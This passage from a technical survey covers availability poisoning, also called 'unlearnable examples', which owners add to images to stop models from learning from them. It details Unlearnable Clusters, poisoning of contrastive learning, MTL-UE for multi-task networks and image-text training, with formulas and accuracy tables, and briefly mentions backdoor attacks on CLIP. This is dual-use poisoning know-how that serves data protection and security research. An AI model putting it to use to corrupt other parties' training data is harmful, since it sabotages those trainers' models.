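*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) presents an attack that forms such groups without labels. An owner who perturbs a whole dataset follows these steps:

1. Pass the clean images through a surrogate network and record the features it extracts from each one.
2. Sort the images into ten clusters with k-means, a method that groups points around a chosen number of centres.
3. For each cluster, train a small generator network to produce one perturbation that moves the features of the cluster's images towards the centre of the next cluster.
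4. Add that perturbation to every image in the cluster.

If Cₖ is a cluster, μₖ₊₁ the centre of the next one, φ the surrogate's features and d a distance, the owner solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_k\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x\in C_k} d\big(\phi(x+\delta_k),\,\mu_{k+1}\big).$$

The last cluster moves towards the first. The method resembles targeted adversarial examples, but with clusters in place of classes and one perturbation per cluster. The owner no longer needs the trainer's labels but has to assume that the trainer's classes roughly match how the surrogate groups similar images. One version uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate. Another uses CLIP's image encoder, which was trained on more than 400 million image-text pairs and so depends less on any fixed list of classes.

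The table gives the clean test accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. For the earlier attacks, the owner used labels predicted by a surrogate model instead of the real ones. The perturbation budget for the clusters was 16/255, twice the usual limit.

| Dataset | Clean | Error-minimising | Deep Confuse | Clusters, ResNet-50 | Clusters, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (37 classes) | 62.31 | 52.96 | 53.72 | 12.21 | 4.69 |
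| Cars | 67.18 | 54.43 | 51.11 | 33.57 | 4.74 |
| Food | 78.97 | 75.47 | 73.13 | 55.29 | 19.07 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 77.76 | 74.20 | 55.12 | 54.80 | 39.78 |

Attacks that use clusters made with CLIP lower accuracy far more than the earlier attacks, but changed labels may not fully explain the difference. On the ImageNet subset, error-minimising noise lowered accuracy by less than four points, even though a surrogate trained on ImageNet should predict mostly correct labels. Something else in the set-up probably weakened the earlier attacks too.

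In a further experiment, the trainer used new labels for Pets, which a language model made by grouping the names of the 37 breeds by meaning into as few as five classes. The network's accuracy stayed close to chance for every grouping. These classes still follow what the pictures show, so labels unrelated to visual similarity, such as Ann and Ben, would be a harder test.

The network evidently also learned to recognise some features of the animals, but could use them only when the perturbation was present. Its accuracy on perturbed test pictures was above 60%. Ten patterns can identify at most ten of the 37 breeds, so a network that relied on the patterns alone would be right about 27% of the time. In principle, a trainer who worked out the patterns could add them to new pictures and get a usable model.

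In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues find little evidence that protective perturbations work outside controlled benchmarks. *Unlearnable Clusters* is unusual in testing its perturbations on two commercial training services, whose networks and settings the owner could not see. On the Cars pictures, with a larger version of CLIP's image network as the surrogate, the perturbations cut accuracy from 48.45% to 22.47% on Microsoft Azure and from 83.74% to 11.49% on Baidu's PaddlePaddle. With error-minimising noise, accuracy was about 44% on both.

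Pretrained weights may weaken this kind of protection as well. Li and colleagues tested 14A, a noise generator meant to carry over from one dataset to another. A pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 65.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 14A's noise, compared with 84.10% on clean images.

### Training without labels

In contrastive learning, the trainer makes two altered views of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains a network to recognise that they belong together. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the network's features for the two views of image i in a batch of B images, s a measure of similarity and τ a constant. A simplified form of the loss is

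$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}.$$

The loss is low when each view is much more similar to its partner than to the views of other images. The trainer uses labels only afterwards, to fit a linear classifier to the frozen network's features, often on a different dataset.

Class-wise noise gives the network limited help in lowering this loss. In a batch of 250 images from ten equally common classes, the noise pattern shared by all dog images narrows the candidates for a view's partner from 250 images to 25. The loss falls from log 250, or 5.5, to log 25, or 3.2. To lower it further, the network has to learn how one dog picture differs from another. The strong augmentation can also damage noise designed for ordinary training.

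He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, therefore change the inner problem. The attacker's full objective is to maximise the clean test loss of the final linear classifier when the network underneath has minimised the contrastive loss on poisoned images. As with error-minimising noise, they replace this with a joint minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}_{i=1}^{B}\big).$$

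The attacker alternates between training the surrogate and adjusting the noise, and differentiates through the augmentations so that the noise still works after they are applied. The noise makes the network give similar representations to two views of a poisoned image, so the network never learns to match two views of a clean image.

Two of the three contrastive methods attacked, MoCo and BYOL, compare the main network with a second copy whose weights slowly follow the main network's. Ordinary training doesn't pass gradients through this copy, but the attacker needs to, because the noise has to work against both networks. Under sample-wise noise, MoCo's accuracy was 74.8% when the attacker left out the copy's gradient and 55.1% when the attacker included it.

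The table gives clean test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, with every training image perturbed by up to 8/255. The name in brackets is the method the attacker simulated.

| Noise | Supervised training | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Error-minimising | 19.9 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Adversarial examples | 8.7 | 81.5 | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| Contrastive, sample-wise (SimCLR) | – | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
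| Contrastive, sample-wise (BYOL) | – | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| Contrastive, class-wise (SimCLR) | 10.2 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Contrastive, class-wise (BYOL) | 10.1 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

Sample-wise contrastive noise can be made without labels, but the attacker has to guess which contrastive method the trainer will use. Noise made for SimCLR did little against BYOL. Class-wise noise transfers better and also ruins supervised training, but it requires labels. It is also fragile. When the trainer added faint random noise to the images, SimCLR's accuracy under the class-wise attack rose to 90.3%, compared with 54.1% under the sample-wise attack. Randomly deleting a quarter of the pixels and reconstructing them from the rest restored accuracy to more than 85% against both attacks.

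The damage carries over to new tasks, so a single attack can weaken several later uses of the same network. He and colleagues used SimCLR to train a network on CIFAR-10 images with sample-wise noise, then fitted linear classifiers to its features using other, clean datasets. Accuracy fell from 47.2% to 16.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.2% to 43.1% on STL-10.

Adding images with sample-wise contrastive noise can also make accuracy lower than training on the clean images alone. With 80% of the images poisoned, SimCLR reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 78.6% when trained on only the clean 20%. At 50%, the difference was only 1.5 points. Adding images with class-wise noise raised accuracy at every poisoning ratio.

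Other attackers start from labelled data and try to disrupt training both with and without labels. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds a term to the attacker's objective that rewards perturbations for being easy to separate by class, which supplies the shortcut for supervised training. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) uses a supervised attack with stronger augmentations, based on the observation that supervised training with strong contrastive augmentations partly imitates contrastive training. This takes less computation than training the surrogate contrastively. In both cases the attacker needs labels to make the noise but does not need to know whether the trainer uses them.

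### Several tasks at once

A trainer may also want one network to do several things with the same picture, such as naming the scene and estimating how far away each object is. With K tasks, the inner problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_k\big(f_k(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i^k\big),$$

where yᵢᵏ is the answer to task k for image i. Depending on the task, this answer can be a class, an outline or a distance for every pixel.

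Ye and colleagues tested error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and one-pixel changes on Taskonomy, a dataset labelled for many tasks. They trained a network on scene classification, keypoint detection, depth estimation and segmentation together. The noise barely affected any of the four, even scene classification. They suggest that the tasks conflict, because a change that makes one task easy may not help another. But noise made for two closely related tasks, object and scene classification, also failed, so conflict is probably not the only cause.

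Ye and colleagues also propose a measure of protection that does not depend on test accuracy. It counts the parameters for which a small change still noticeably affects the training loss, and divides that number by the count for clean training. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 0.19 for error-minimising noise and 1.64 for TAP, although the two left similar accuracy (26.52% and 29.85%). They conclude that TAP teaches a network wrong features instead of stopping it from learning. But the ratio is hard to use as a guide to protection, because for one-pixel changes it was 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and 1.43 on 100 ImageNet classes, where accuracy was only 3.30%.

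Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MTL-UE*, found that existing types of noise can harm a network trained on several tasks. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, error-minimising noise lowered the share of pixels the network classified correctly from 75.01% to 46.22% and raised the average depth error from 0.39 to 0.61. This conflicts with the Taskonomy results. NYUv2 has only 795 training images, which may make the network easier to mislead, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

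Class-wise noise becomes impractical when there are many tasks. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has 40 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, too many for the owner to use a separate pattern for each. In MTL-UE, the owner learns one vector for each answer to each task, 80 in all. A generator network combines the 40 vectors that apply to a face with features of the image and outputs a perturbation of up to 8/255. Two penalties keep the vectors distinct, within each task and between tasks. The owner can train the generator with the loss of an earlier attack, such as error-minimising noise or TAP.

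The table gives average clean test accuracy (%) over CelebA's 40 attributes.

| Noise | One network for all attributes | A separate network for each attribute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11 | 90.35 |
| Error-minimising | 75.66 | 89.91 |
| TAP | 85.24 | 87.00 |
| Autoregressive, one patch per task | 73.12 | 84.41 |
| MTL-UE with error-minimising loss | 74.38 | 74.26 |
| MTL-UE with TAP loss | 59.51 | 68.65 |

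The earlier attacks did little to networks that learned only one attribute. MTL-UE lowered the accuracy of those networks by a further 16 points with the error-minimising loss and 18 with the TAP loss. On the shared network, it lowered accuracy by 26 points more than TAP did, but only about one point more than error-minimising noise. Accuracy can make a poisoned network look more useful than it is, because if only one face in ten has an attribute, a network that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

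MTL-UE removes the assumption of a single task, but the owner has to know every task and have labels for it. Yu and colleagues protected only the age and race tasks in UTKFace, a dataset of faces that also has gender labels. A network trained only on gender still reached 90.95% accuracy, compared with 91.86% on clean data. They present this as useful for owners who want to allow some uses, but an owner who fails to foresee a task may get almost no protection against it.

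### Captions in place of labels

Image-text training, the method behind CLIP, uses a loss much like the contrastive one above, but matches each image with its caption instead of with a second view. A pattern shared by all dog pictures would help the network find the captions that mention dogs, but not the right one among them. The attacker needs noise that lets the network predict more of the caption, and so has to know the text. An owner who publishes a picture with a caption knows the text used in training, unless the trainer replaces it with one written by another model.

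Much of the early work on poisoning this kind of training had narrower aims than availability attacks. Carlini and Terzis's study of CLIP, for example, covered targeted and backdoor attacks, according to He and colleagues. Work on availability came later, including a 2024 method by Liu, Jia and colleagues for protecting data against image-text training.
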